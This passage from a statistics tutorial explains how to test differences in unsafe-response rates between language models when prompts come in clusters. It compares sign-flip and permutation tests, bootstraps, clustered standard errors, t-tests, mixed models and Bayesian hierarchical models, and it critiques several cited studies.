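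In simulations with 25 to 45 rows and as many columns, the exact test rejected a true null hypothesis between 1.2% and 2.5% of the time at the 5% level. A t-test with standard errors designed for two-way clustering rejected it 6.5% to 14.7% of the time, and a bootstrap version 4.8% to 9.5%. The exact test still had reasonable power. In one setting with 25 rows and columns, it detected a moderate effect 80% of the time, compared with 68% for the bootstrap. It compared less well when errors within a column were strongly correlated. In the most correlated setting, its power against the largest effect was 43%, compared with 64% for a t-test that also rejected true null hypotheses too often. The smallest of these tables had several times as many models as a typical safety evaluation.

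Missing cells reduce power further. If some models never ran on some clusters, a reordering may move a gap into a cell that has data. Guo and colleagues therefore permute only within blocks where every cell is present. The gaps must be unrelated to the errors after accounting for the covariates. An evaluation would break this condition if, for example, a provider's filter blocked a model's most dangerous responses and the evaluators left those clusters out.

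### Flipping signs by row and column

Guo and colleagues also describe a sign-flip version for errors whose spread differs from cell to cell. It assumes double sign symmetry, meaning that for any signs $s_i$ and $t_j$, the array $s_it_j\varepsilon_{ij}$ has the same joint distribution as $\varepsilon_{ij}$. Unlike permutations, sign flips change the table's total, so they could in principle test a constant effect such as $\theta$.

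Double sign symmetry holds for errors of the form $h(x_{ij})\,u_iv_j$, where $u_i$ and $v_j$ are independent and symmetric, but it rules out additive effects. Reversing only $t_j$, the sign applied to column $j$, changes the sign of the covariance between $\varepsilon_{ij}$ and every other error in row $i$. Symmetry requires that covariance to stay the same, so it must be zero, but in the additive model it is $\sigma_u^2$. The same argument for columns rules out a nonzero $\sigma_v^2$.

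In a product model, a model with a large $u_i$ responds strongly to the new system prompt on every cluster, but the sign of $v_j$ determines whether it gets safer or less safe on cluster $j$. This product form doesn't describe a model that improves a little on nearly every cluster. If an analyst flipped signs this way in the example with four models, ten clusters and equal variances, the flipped averages would have an expected variance of $0.075\,\sigma^2$, a fifth of the true $0.375\,\sigma^2$. Guo and colleagues' simulation, in which the method rejected a true null hypothesis 1.4% of the time, used errors without additive row or column effects.

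### Randomising conditions within cells

Random assignment gives an exact test without assumptions about $u_i$ or $v_c$. Suppose each cell has 20 prompts, and the evaluator randomly assigns ten to the new system prompt and the other ten to the old one. The analyst then shuffles the condition labels within each cell and recomputes the overall difference. Guo and colleagues include this design as a special case of their method, in which each combination of row and column can have an arbitrary effect.

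The smallest possible p-value is low enough here, because a single cell has $\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756$ arrangements. But the test is exact only under the sharp null, that the system prompt changes no response from any tested model. If the prompt helps some models and harms others, the sharp null is false and the test may reject it even if $\theta = 0$.

Suppose there are four models and ten clusters, and every model has an unsafe-response rate of about 30%. Suppose also that $u_i$, $v_c$ and the interaction each have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Sampling noise then gives the overall difference a variance of 10.5 squared percentage points, and the varying effects add 9.4. The shuffles reproduce almost only the noise, so the test rejects about 15% of the time when the average effect over both populations is zero. Those rejections are correct for these 40 cells, where the prompt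 did change something, but they would be false alarms for a claim about language models in general.

Shuffling within cells has no power if each cell received only one system prompt, because every shuffle returns the same data. If the evaluator chose each cell's prompt by coin toss, the analyst can instead repeat the tosses for whole cells. That test is also exact under the sharp null, though differences between models and between clusters add noise to the comparison.

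### Shoppers and wordings in a simulated survey

Helm and Priebe's survey has the same crossed layout, with simulated shoppers as rows and wordings of a message as columns. Their false-alarm experiment compared two sets of wordings of one message. The sign test over shoppers rejected the null hypothesis far too often, while flipping signs by wording rejected it about as often as it should.

These results agree with the additive model if each message has its own wording effects. All shoppers then share the same average of the $v_c$, and the sign test does not account for this shared average. The model printed in the paper instead gives both messages the same wording effects, which cancel under the null hypothesis.

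The sign test is valid in that model, contrary to the paper's first theorem. The proof is correct that the shared shift makes shoppers' answers correlated, but it relies on the mistaken assumption that the differences between answers are correlated too. Giving each message its own shifts would make the theorem true and the model match the experiment.

The experiment also doesn't test for error from shoppers' lasting preferences for one set of wordings over the other. Both sets describe sneakers, so no shopper has such a preference, and $u_i$ is zero. Shoppers do differ in their preferences between sneakers and boots, and flipping by wording ignores that variation, which is an error if the claim is about a population of shoppers. The error is small with 50 shoppers. If there are also ten wordings and the variances are equal, the variance ratio is 1.2 and the false-alarm rate is about 7%.

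The second problem is the small number of wordings. Helm and Priebe report that the two 14-billion-parameter models detected a difference between sneakers and boots in 47% to 67% of samples with only five wordings of each message. A two-sided sign-flip test on five wordings can't give a p-value below 0.0625, so an exact test at the 5% level would never have rejected. According to another of their theorems, power approaches 100% as the number of shoppers grows, even with one wording. They prove this by assuming that the average of the random signs is below 1 in absolute value at least 95% of the time. With five signs, this assumption fails because the average is 1 or -1 with probability 6.25%.

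The printed algorithm draws sign patterns at random and divides the count by the number of draws, without adding one. It can therefore report a p-value of 0.05 or less when the exact p-value is 0.0625. When all five wordings agree, it does so about 40% of the time with 100 draws and 5% to 6% of the time with 1,000. Random draws are therefore unlikely to explain rejection rates as high as 67%. A one-sided test, or code that ignored ties, would produce rates like these.

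This limit comes from the choice of test. The sentences about sneakers are not individually paired with the sentences about boots, so the analyst can instead shuffle the message labels among all ten wordings. There are 252 ways to divide the wordings in this label permutation test, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.0079.

The limit also strengthens the case for Helm and Priebe's advice to spend a fixed budget on more wordings instead of more repeats. With 50 shoppers, moving from 5 wordings and 20 repeats to 20 wordings and 5 repeats raised the reported power from 16% to 67% for Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model and from 29% to 90% for Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model. The advice is sound because more wordings reduce variance that repeats can't reduce. The contrast would be even greater for an exact sign-flip test, which would have zero power with five wordings.

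### Resampling crossed tables

The bootstrap has a similar limitation, even though it doesn't require the table to keep its distribution under sign flips. McCullagh (2000) proved the limitation for tables with separate exchangeability in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays*, which studies the variance of the overall average and compares two ways to resample.

The simpler method draws single cells with replacement. It treats the cells as independent, so it misses most of the variance from row and column effects. With four models, ten clusters and equal variances, its variance estimate averages $0.066\,\sigma^2$, while the true variance is $0.375\,\sigma^2$. The other method samples rows and columns separately and keeps the cells where they meet. Its estimate averages $0.336\,\sigma^2$ in the same example. But if neither models nor clusters vary, this second method's estimate is too large,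 by a factor of 2.3 in this table and 3 in a very large one.

McCullagh then showed that no scheme of this type can estimate the variance consistently, meaning with an error that vanishes as the table grows. The unbiased estimate is

$$\frac{MS_r + MS_c - MS_e}{MK},$$

where the three mean squares measure the variation between rows, between columns and in what remains. Because of the minus sign, the estimate can be negative. A bootstrap variance is also a quadratic function of the data, provided the choice of cells doesn't depend on the results, but a variance can never be negative. McCullagh proved that every consistent estimate of this quadratic kind takes negative values for some tables, so no bootstrap variance can be one of them.

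Although this result limits resampling, an analyst can still obtain a consistent variance estimate by replacing any negative component with zero. The estimate is then no longer quadratic. McCullagh also found that dividing the resampled average by such an estimate gives a ratio with the correct distribution in large tables, but computing that ratio requires the variance that the bootstrap was supposed to supply.

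*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) extends the analysis of resampling rows and columns separately to tables with many missing entries and unequal variances. In one example, Netflix's set of over 100 million film ratings, a typical rating shares its customer with about 646 ratings and its film with about 56,200. Resampling individual ratings understates the contributions of customers and films to the variance by roughly those factors. Resampling customers and films separately overstates the variance, but usually only slightly. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2012) applies the same approach to data with more than two crossed factors, such as models, templates and topics.

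Owen's result depends on having many rows and many columns. Resampling four models with replacement gives only 35 different collections, and in 1.6% of draws all four rows are the same model.

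## What to use when no exact test fits

A team often has no useful exact test if it has only five templates, has to adjust for prompt features that differ between clusters, or wants to draw conclusions about new models as well as new prompts. The usual substitutes are clustered standard errors, t-tests, bootstraps, mixed models and Bayesian models. These can work where a sign-flip test can't because they make more assumptions about the clusters, but six to fifteen clusters are too few to check most of them.

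### Clustered standard errors

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a sample from a much larger population, so his method aims at claims about new clusters. For paired differences between two models on $N$ prompts, with an average difference of $\bar D$, his clustered standard error is

$$SE = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_k\sum_i\sum_j (D_{ki}-\bar D)(D_{kj}-\bar D)} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_k\Bigl(\sum_j (D_{kj}-\bar D)\Bigr)^2}.$$

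The right-hand form sums the deviations within each cluster before squaring, which accounts for any correlation between prompts in the same cluster. The 95% interval is $\bar D \pm 1.96 \times SE$.

Miller's 2024 results for Anthropic models gave an early indication that ignoring clustering can make standard errors much too small. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, 1.88 times on MGSM, which has each mathematics question in several languages, and 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. These ratios are for a single model's score and may be smaller for a paired difference.

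Miller lists between 250 and 1,045 clusters for those three benchmarks. In the invented data with eight templates, the formula gives a standard error of 3.7 percentage points for the 9-point gap between A and B, and a p-value of 0.016. Flipping single prompts, which ignores the templates, gave 0.015, so the clustered standard error offers almost no protection here.

The method gives too many false alarms with few clusters, for two reasons. First, it measures deviations from the sample's own average, which makes the standard error about 6% too small with eight equal clusters. Second, using the factor 1.96 assumes that the standard error is known, but it is estimated from eight totals and is sometimes far too small by chance. If the cluster totals are normally distributed with equal variances, a nominal 5% test gives false alarms 13% of the time with six clusters, 11% with eight, 10% with ten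 and 8% with fifteen.

### The t-test on cluster means

If the clusters are equal in size, correcting both errors gives an ordinary t-test on the cluster means. For the eight templates, $t = 2.26$ with 7 degrees of freedom ($p = 0.058$). The 95% interval is -0.4 to 18.4 percentage points, close to the exact interval of -1.3 to 18.7. The interval from the clustered standard error, 1.7 to 16.3, is much narrower and excludes zero.

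The textbook t-test assumes that all clusters have the same variance, which is unlikely when some templates are noisier than others. Ibragimov and Müller (2010), in *t−statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference*, pointed out that this assumption is usually unnecessary. They relied on a theorem of Bakirov and Székely about independent normal observations with a common mean and any variances. For such observations, a two-sided t-test at any level up to 8.3% rejects a true null hypothesis no more often than that level, whatever the number of clusters. At the 10% level, this holds for 2 to 14 clusters. With 15 or more, it can fail if 14 clusters share one variance and the rest have almost none.

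The p-value of 0.058 is below 8.3%, so it remains valid even if the templates have very different variances. By symmetry, a one-sided test at the 5% level is also valid with up to 14 clusters. Unequal variances make the test conservative, which reduces its power. In Ibragimov and Müller's calculations, the false-alarm rate of a 5% test could fall far below 5% with four clusters but not much below 4% with 16.

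The theorem also covers normal observations with random variances, which includes many symmetric distributions with long tails. The sign-flip test is exact for all of these distributions too, so the t-test is worth using, despite its extra assumption, mainly when it adds power, especially with fewer than six clusters. For the first five templates alone, the t-test gives a p-value of 0.005, while the sign-flip test can't give one below 0.0625.

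That improvement comes entirely from the assumed shape of the distribution. Suppose two models differ by almost exactly 10 points on every template, and a coin toss decides which is less safe on each. With four templates, all the differences have the same sign 12.5% of the time. Their spread is then close to zero, so $t$ is very large and the test rejects. The theorem doesn't cover this distribution, which is symmetric but has no tails. It also doesn't cover skewed differences, such as those from a rare severe failure.

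A team that compares trained with untrained models needs a two-sample version. *Inference with few heterogeneous clusters* (Ibragimov and Müller, 2016) extends the approach to treated and control clusters. Here, models or families of models would take the place of clusters. The choice of degrees of freedom matters when one group varies much less than the other. In the earlier example, where four trained models barely varied but four untrained ones did, the permutation test gave false alarms 12.5% of the time. If the untrained models' rates are normally distributed, a two-sample t-test gives false alarms 9% of the time with the usual 6 degrees of freedom, and 5% of the time with 3, which is one fewer than the number of models in each group.

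### Wild cluster bootstrap and residual randomisation

Neither the t-test nor the sign-flip test adjusts for features of individual prompts. Suppose some templates consist mostly of English prompts and others mostly of translations, and the gap between A and B depends on the language. The team could fit the regression

$$D_{kj} = \theta + \delta x_{kj} + \text{error},$$

where $x_{kj}$ indicates a translated prompt, measured from its average over all prompts, so that $\theta$ is the gap at the average mix of languages. The wild cluster bootstrap tests whether $\theta = 0$ in three steps.

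1. Fit the regression with $\theta$ fixed at zero, and keep the fitted values and residuals.
2. Give each cluster a random sign, multiply all its residuals by that sign, and add them back to the fitted values.
3. Estimate $\theta$ from the new data with the full regression. Repeat for many sign patterns, and compare the results with the original estimate.

Without the language term, the fitted values are all zero, so the residuals are the differences themselves and the procedure is the sign-flip test, as Canay, Santos and Shaikh (2021) observe in *The Wild Bootstrap with a "Small" Number of "Large" Clusters*. Including the term adds error to the residuals because $\delta$ is estimated, and flipping the signs of whole clusters can turn that error into an apparent gap between the models.

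Canay, Santos and Shaikh proved that this error is harmless when the clusters are large and have similar enough covariates. Roughly, the covariates must have the same variances and correlations in every cluster, up to an overall scale. The effect must also be the same in every cluster, as in the theory of approximate symmetry. If the analyst studentises the statistic, the false-alarm rate can exceed the stated level by up to $2^{1-K}$, which is 0.8 percentage points with eight clusters and 3.1 with six.

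In one of their simulation settings, with dissimilar clusters and three covariates, a test at the 10% level rejected a true null hypothesis up to 39% of the time with five clusters and 26% with eight. With eight clusters, either studentising or including a separate intercept for each cluster reduced the rate to about 13%. The team can't use separate intercepts here because they would absorb $\theta$, the gap it wants to test.

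The wild cluster bootstrap can also fail with many clusters. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that the version with random signs is inconsistent for a class of heavy-tailed data with infinite variance (tail indices between 1 and 2). Unsafe-response rates are bounded, so an evaluation would come close to this case only if a few clusters held a large share of the prompts.

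*Life After Bootstrap* (Toulis, 2019) generalises the idea as residual randomisation. The analyst chooses a symmetry that the errors plausibly have and applies it to the residuals, for example by flipping their signs by cluster or shuffling them within clusters. Shuffling doesn't require similar clusters if the analyst first centres the covariates within each one. But centring removes $\theta$, so this version can't test the average gap between two models.

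For sign flips, Toulis requires the same similarity between clusters, unless there are many clusters and none dominates. He measures dominance by squaring each cluster's share of the data and adding up the squares, and the total should be close to zero. For eight equal clusters it is 0.125, so a small evaluation has to rely on similarity.

If the similarity is exact, the test is exact for any sample size. An evaluator who writes the prompts can arrange this, for example by giving every template 10 English prompts and 15 translations. But the language effect then adds the same amount to every template's average, so flipping the signs of those averages already gives an exact test of the overall gap at that mix. Regression methods are therefore most reliable when the prompts are balanced, which is also when a team has little need for them. They are a reasonable choice for modest imbalances in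 an existing evaluation, but for a new evaluation it is better to balance the prompts.

Some features can't be balanced within templates. If people wrote four templates and a language model wrote the other four, authorship is constant within each template and the similarity condition fails. The team can compare the two sets of template differences with a label permutation test, which has 70 arrangements.

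### Mixed models and the missing interaction

A mixed model is a regression that treats some effects as fixed quantities and others as random draws from a population. It can analyse several models at once and handle clusters of different sizes. The claim it supports depends on which random effects the analyst includes.

In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes applied a mixed model to the results of six open models on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. In paired tests on single questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three still did after Bonferroni's or Holm's correction. Two of those three differences were also significant in the mixed model. The third, between Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B, had a p-value of 0.0034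 against a cutoff of 0.0033.

The fitted model is the earlier equation for a single response, $Y_{ikj}$, without the model-by-subject term $\gamma_{ik}$. It has random effects for subjects ($\beta_k$) and for questions within subjects ($\eta_{kj}$). Both cancel when we subtract one model's score from another's, so the variance of the gap is $2\sigma_\varepsilon^2/N$, where $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the noise variance and $N$ is the number of questions. The number of subjects does not affect this variance, so the same 1,497 questions would give the same standard error if they came from only three subjects.

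The reported standard errors are consistent with this, at 0.0130 for the mixed model and 0.0128 for the paired test. Although the mixed model includes a random effect for subjects, it is essentially a question-level test. Its p-values support claims about new questions from these 14 subjects, but not about new subjects.

A modest interaction between model and subject would change the conclusions. Suppose the gap between two models varies across subjects with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.01 between differences in the same subject. With 14 subjects of equal size, the standard error rises from 0.0130 to 0.0186. The largest gap, 5.3 points, then has a p-value of about 0.0045 even by the normal approximation, so none of the 15 pairs would pass Bonferroni's cutoff for a claim about new subjects.

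The remedy is to add a random effect for each combination of model and cluster. With two models and equal clusters, the analysis then normally reduces to the t-test on cluster means. With more models, it can pool the interaction variance across all of them. Four models on six clusters give 15 degrees of freedom instead of 5, which lowers the critical value of $t$ from 2.57 to 2.13.

That gain requires the interaction to vary equally for every pair of models. Sibling models usually violate this because they share weaknesses, so the gap between them varies less than the gap between unrelated models. Three of Mandujano Reyes's six models were versions of Mistral-7B and two were versions of Yi-6B. Pooling would overstate the uncertainty in comparisons between siblings and understate it in comparisons between unrelated models.

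Software can also effectively drop the interaction without the analyst noticing, by estimating its variance as zero. With eight templates of 25 prompts each and a correlation of 0.05 between differences within a template, this happens in about 13% of evaluations. In an early version of a simulation, Mandujano Reyes found that a mixed model fitted to weakly clustered yes-or-no data could estimate every random effect as zero. For comparing two models, the t-test on cluster means avoids this problem because it doesn't estimate the interaction separately.

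### Crossed random effects

When a team tests a new system prompt on several models and prompt clusters and wants to generalise to the wider populations of both, no sign-flip test on the full table is exact. A mixed model with crossed random effects is designed for this kind of generalisation. It estimates separate variances for the model effects $u_i$, the cluster effects $v_c$ and the remaining variation $w_{ic}$, and all three contribute to the standard error of the average change $\theta$.

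In the invented table of four models and ten clusters, the average change was -5 percentage points. Flipping clusters gave a p-value of 0.002, and flipping models gave 0.25. If the mean square for the remaining variation is 6, the crossed analysis, which addresses the question the team asked, gives a standard error of 2.9 points. With about 3 degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.18 and the 95% interval runs from about -14 to 4. The ten consistent clusters do little to narrow this interval because almost all of the standard error comes from differences between models.

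A variance estimated from only four models is very imprecise. If the effects are normally distributed, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from four values runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate. The four models' average changes have a standard deviation of 5.8 points, so the interval for the true value is 3 to 22 points. With ten models, the interval would run from 0.69 to 1.8 times the estimate.

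The test should account for this uncertainty through its degrees of freedom. Some mixed-model software uses a normal approximation instead, which with four models can give false alarms about 14% of the time when most of the variation is between models. The Satterthwaite and Kenward–Roger methods are better because they estimate the degrees of freedom from the data.

They don't help when the estimated variance between models is zero. If $u_i$ has half the standard deviation of $w_{ic}$, this happens in about one evaluation in six with four models and ten clusters. The software then treats the four models as if they all responded alike, so the result applies only to those models. A team with four models can use a crossed analysis to show how uncertain a general claim is, but it shouldn't rely on a significant result.

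### Bayesian hierarchical models

A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of an unknown quantity was beforehand. The analyst can use the resulting posterior distribution to find the probability that A is less safe than B. A hierarchical model has a distribution for the clusters as well as for the responses, so it can support a claim about new clusters.

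Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend Bayesian methods for small evaluations. In simulations with 100 independent questions, 92.5% of the nominal 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true accuracy. On a real benchmark with 20 questions, some of these intervals had zero width and others extended beyond 100%. When the questions came in clusters, intervals based on the clustered standard error were also too narrow in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters had close to the right coverage at every sample size.

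The simulations favoured that model because they drew the strength of clustering from the same prior that the analysis used. A later check by Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution of average accuracy but not of clustering. The prior for clustering is also more informative than it looks, since it implies a median correlation of 0.59 between one model's scores in the same cluster and only a 1 in 8,000 chance that the correlation is below 0.1. Their statistical model for paired comparisons assumes independent questions, so it doesn't cover comparisons of two models on clustered prompts.

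*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that is a closer match. The method compares two classifiers on several data sets, which correspond to clusters, and calculates the probability that the classifiers are practically equivalent. This is useful to a safety team because a non-significant test can't show that two models are about equally safe.

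To see how much the prior matters, take the eight invented templates and let $\bar D_k$ be the average gap on template $k$. A simple hierarchical model is

$$\bar D_k \sim N(\theta + g_k,\; s^2), \qquad g_k \sim N(0, \sigma_g^2).$$

The sampling error $s$ is 9.8 percentage points. With a flat prior on $\theta$, the probability that A is less safe on average depends on the prior for $\sigma_g$, the standard deviation of the true gap across templates.

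| Prior for $\sigma_g$ | Probability that A is less safe on average |
|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | 99.5% |
| Positive half of a normal distribution with standard deviation 5 points | 98.9% |
| Uniform from 0 to 100 points | 96.6% |
| Exactly 20 points | 87% |

Doubling the remaining probability gives a rough equivalent of a two-sided p-value, which is 0.02 with the half-normal prior and 0.07 with the uniform prior. Both priors are defensible, but only the half-normal gives a value below 5%. A team can narrow the choice of prior by using paired differences between earlier models on similar templates.

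Priors matter even more for rare failures. Suppose a team thinks it equally likely that A is 10 points safer on every template or that A has the rare severe failure described earlier, which eight templates miss 43% of the time. Seeing no severe failure on eight templates then lowers the probability that A has one only from 50% to 30%. A Bayesian analysis can include that remaining doubt, whereas a team using the model with normally distributed $g_k$ would conclude that A is safer.

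### Clustering safety prompts by embedding

All these methods require knowing which prompts belong together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) infers the clusters with a Bayesian model. It converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups prompts with similar embeddings. In the model, every prompt in a cluster has the same success probability, and the number of clusters is unknown.

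They tested the method on two models with 2.8 billion parameters and four sets of attack prompts from Garak, a security testing tool, with 25 responses to each prompt. Its mean absolute error was 4% to 73% lower than that of methods that ignore clusters. They measured this error on held-out prompts and split the data so that related prompts appeared on both sides. The improvement is therefore good evidence that similar prompts produce similar results, but much weaker evidence of how well the method would predict results for new kinds of attack.

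The reported intervals confirm this limit. Allowing for clusters usually widens an interval, but with sentence embeddings all eight intervals were narrower than the naive ones. For one model on one set of attacks, the interval shrank from 22–40% to 24–28%. This is probably because the method averages the success rates of the clusters it found, without a distribution for unobserved clusters. Its intervals describe the existing clusters and are for one model's success rate, not a paired difference.

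The prior on the number of clusters also needs care. For $n$ prompts, it has a mean of about $n/2 + 1$ and a standard deviation of about $0.7\sqrt{n}$. With 200 prompts, the mean is about 101 clusters and the standard deviation is about 10. The algorithm draws candidate numbers of clusters from this prior, so in practice it would never draw eight, even if the prompts came from eight templates. Llewellyn and colleagues report that their results were sensitive only to particularly informative priors, but a team that knows how it built its prompts should use that knowledge instead.

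Embeddings could still help a team group prompts from an unfamiliar benchmark before a sign-flip test. The team should then choose the number of clusters from the prompts' wording alone, because choosing it partly from the responses, as the Bayesian model does, would invalidate the exact test.

### Matching the method to the claim

The table gives an exact test wherever one suits the design. The other methods require stronger conditions, which can seldom be verified in a small evaluation.

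| Design | Claim about | Method | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models on the same prompts | These prompts | Sign flips by prompt | Independent responses; exact under the sharp null |
| Two models, six or more clusters | New clusters | Sign flips by cluster | Independent, symmetric cluster differences |
| Two models, three to five clusters | New clusters | t-test on cluster means | Independent, roughly normal cluster differences |
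| Two models, hundreds of clusters | New clusters | Clustered standard error | No cluster dominates |
| Two models, unbalanced prompt features | New clusters | Studentised wild cluster bootstrap or residual randomisation | Clusters with similar features |
| Several named models, six to fifteen clusters | New clusters | Mixed model with a model-by-cluster term, and Holm's correction | Normal interaction, equally variable for all pairs |
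| Trained and untrained models | New models, same clusters | Label permutation by model or family | Exchangeable models or families |
| One change on six or more models and as many clusters | New models and new clusters | Sign flips on cells that share no model or cluster | Symmetric effects, with cells assigned in advance |
| One change on fewer than six models | New models and new clusters | Crossed random effects with few degrees of freedom | Normal effects; treat the result as exploratory |
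| Two models, few clusters, possible rare failures | New clusters | Bayesian hierarchical model that allows for such failures | Results reported under several priors |
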